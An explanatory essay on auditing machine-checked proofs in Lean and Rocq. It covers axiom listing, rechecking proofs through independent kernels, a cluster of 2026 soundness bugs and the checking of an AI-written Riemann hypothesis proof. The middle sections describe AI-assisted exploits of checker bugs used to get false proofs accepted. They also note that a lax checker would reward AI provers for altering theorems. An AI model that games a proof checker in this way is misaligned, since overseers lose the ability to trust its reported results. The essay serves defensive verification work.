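A statement also depends on every definition it uses. Axiom Math's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom had proved it. A proof is reasonable evidence against accidental errors in the definitions, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false. It is weaker evidence when a search program has chosen both the definitions and the proof, as Coquand found with Guard's definition of `thmT`.

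Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the advertised one. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The formal proof can also differ from the written one, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found with OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026). In that case, the theorem is still true if the Lean code states it correctly, but the Lean proof isn't evidence that the written argument works.

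*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a way to make long statements easier to read. Hickey directed AI agents that built a verified compiler and a processor design. For each specification, the agents also had to write a simpler statement and prove that the specification implied it. The simpler statement may therefore leave out some of what the agents proved, but it includes nothing they didn't prove.

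### Listing the axioms

In Lean, one command lists the axioms behind a theorem:

```
#print axioms checker_sound
'checker_sound' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

In Lean, `#print axioms checker_sound` lists the axioms that the proof depends on. The three standard ones are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a gap, possibly in a file it imports. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on compiled code, and any other name is an extra axiom that needs justification. Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions checker_sound`, which prints "Closed under the global context" if there is nothing to list.

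Neither command lists conditions stated in the theorem itself. Kumar and colleagues' soundness theorem for HOL begins "if `mem` obeys the set axioms", and an auditor has to read the statement to find that assumption.

The list that `Print Assumptions` produces can also be wrong. VulnCheck, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, describes a case in which Rocq loses the record that a dependency switched off universe checking. The command then reports no assumptions, although the dependency can prove anything. Rocq's developers list this bug as unfixed and rate the risk as moderate for users who don't run `coqchk`, the standalone checker, which rejects the compiled file.

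### Rechecking from a clean state

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. That's enough for everyday work, but the same process has also run every tactic and command in the file, and such code can interfere with the kernel's records. Lean's stricter checks therefore move the proof away from the code that produced it:

| Check | What it adds |
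|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Finds gaps and extra axioms, including those in imported files |
| `lean4checker --fresh` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel in a new process |
| `comparator` | Builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, replays it outside, and compares the theorem with a statement the auditor supplies |
| `lake check --paranoid` | Exports the proof and runs it through several different kernels |

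For `comparator`, the auditor writes the statement in a trusted file, here called `Challenge`, and leaves out the proof. Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows a configuration like this one:

```
{ "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module":  "Solution",
  "theorem_names":    ["checker_sound"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda":    false }
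```

Changing the last line to `true` adds nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust. The newer `lake check --paranoid` runs nanoda, Lean4Lean and two verified kernels as well as the official one. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might give a wrong answer (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

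Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, compared the strict checker `comparator` with their own faster tool, which checks the statement and the axioms but doesn't replay the proofs. On 1,000 real requests, `comparator`'s median time was 99 times longer. The faster tool suits the training of AI provers, which can require thousands of checks per step. Even in training, the statement has to match exactly, because a checker that accepted altered theorems would reward the model for altering them.

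In Rocq, `coqchk` rechecks compiled files in a separate process. MetaRocq's verified checker can serve as a second kernel for the smaller developments it covers.

### Compiled code and the layers below

A Lean proof that uses `native_decide` depends on the compiler, and external checkers can't check it because they have no access to the compiler. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 to review code, found a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The team used this mismatch to get check marks beside a tiny "proof" of the theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault, and the axiom list reveals such proofs. In Rocq, `vm_compute` and `native_compute` don't appear in the output of `Print Assumptions`, so an auditor has to search the source for them.

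To find what else a proof omits, the auditor compares the real program's features with the definitions in the theorem. MetaRocq's definitions omit eta-conversion, for instance, and Candle's theorem doesn't cover the display that people normally read. The software that the program runs on is easier to overlook. In April 2026, kirancodes.me reported a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The error was found in the runtime of a program with a correctness proof, and a small malformed file could trigger it. The proof covered the program's Lean source but not the runtime.

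### How often the checkers have been wrong

Coq's developers count about one critical kernel bug a year, and the source code includes a public list of those found since version 8.0. More recent cases include the guard checker error fixed in Rocq 9.1 in 2025 and a flaw in universe checking that Vladimir Vasilev reported in August 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records the universe checking flaw, and Fedora's packages for Rocq 9.3.0 contain the fix.

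Lean had very few known soundness bugs for years, then a cluster in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), published on 22 July, a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process. People who used `comparator` were safe.

The next bug did get past `comparator`, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged six days later. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain datatype definitions. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

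The false proof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developer had fixed the nanoda bug a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design. Completing the unfinished part of Lean4Lean's own proof would have exposed the bug.

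Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in security to search the kernel and found several more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the fixes. One of these bugs could also get past `comparator` when `comparator` ran without a second kernel.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, uses the Collatz case to argue that independent checkers aren't worth the effort. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed, and compared them to a spare car on a trailer that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake Selsam had found. These were deliberate tests, so they show that a second kernel catches errors the first one misses, but not that nanoda has stopped a false proof that someone tried to pass off as real. Even the Collatz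 proof needed a separate bug in each kernel.

The cluster of bugs probably reflects better searching more than worse code. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes it to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, hadn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. That's reassuring about past proofs, but an auditor who receives a proof from an unknown agent can't rely on that observation.

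### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib already contained the statement, which amounts to this:

```
for every complex number s other than 1:
  if zeta(s) = 0 and s is not one of -2, -4, -6, ...
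  then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The Riemann hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which are well-known zeros of the zeta function. Zeta is undefined at 1, but Lean functions need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the statement has to exclude 1. A careful reader also checks that 1/2 in the Lean code is a division of real numbers, because Lean would round the same division of natural numbers down to 0.

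Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published these results on the day of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors |
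| Listing the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replaying every module through Lean's kernel | Accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a verified kernel, on the exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Lean4Lean on every module | Accepted |

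Two of these results needed a second attempt. Five modules exceeded Lean4Lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The version of con-leche included with Lean 4.36.0 returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the proof's datatypes, but a newer version supported it.

Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the compiled-code bug that Ilunga found. The axiom list shows that the proof never relies on compiled code, so the bug doesn't affect it.

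The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Someone had also put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools had confirmed that it was the theorem Alpöge had proved. The kernels worked on the exported data, so malicious code in the source could not interfere with them.

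These checks established that the Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib, follows from Lean's axioms. Readers still had to judge whether Mathlib's definition of zeta is the usual one, a question experts had examined before the proof existed. The checks didn't explain why the hypothesis is true, which the communities left to mathematicians. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the con-leche run with about 50 GB of memory.

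### Applying the list to con-leche

Con-leche is a Lean checker written in Lean, with a finished soundness proof, and it achieves what Carneiro set out to do with Lean4Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. `False` is false in any such model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, so the version that declined the Riemann proof didn't contradict the theorem.

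The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if Lean could prove without one that con-leche never accepts `False` and that con-leche accepts everything Lean proves, Lean would have proved its own consistency.

De Moura states that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. This is the weakest point of the claim, since bugs in that kernel were the reason for building con-leche. An auditor should recheck the proof with nanoda. Running con-leche on its own proof would add less, because if the proof is faulty, con-leche might accept it too.

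Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, including its large-number library. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove in Lean that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to affect both versions for both to accept the same false proof. A mistake in the shared soundness proof could still affect both. Candle doesn't need this precaution because its proof extends to the machine code.

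### Questions that no further proof can answer

According to Hickey, no checker can settle whether a specification describes what people want, or whether a proved statement means what its readers think. A proof can show that one formal statement implies another, but a person still has to judge whether a formal statement matches what was intended. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program halts.

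People also have to decide whether to accept the set theory behind con-leche or Candle, since a proof of its consistency would need a further assumption. Verified checkers have a similar problem, since some program has to check the proof that a checker is correct. Eventually, people have to trust a program for other reasons, such as having read its code or compared its answers with those of other checkers.

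No theorem can establish that a particular processor worked correctly during a particular run. Repeating the check on different machines makes an undetected fault much less likely, but the evidence this repetition provides is experimental.
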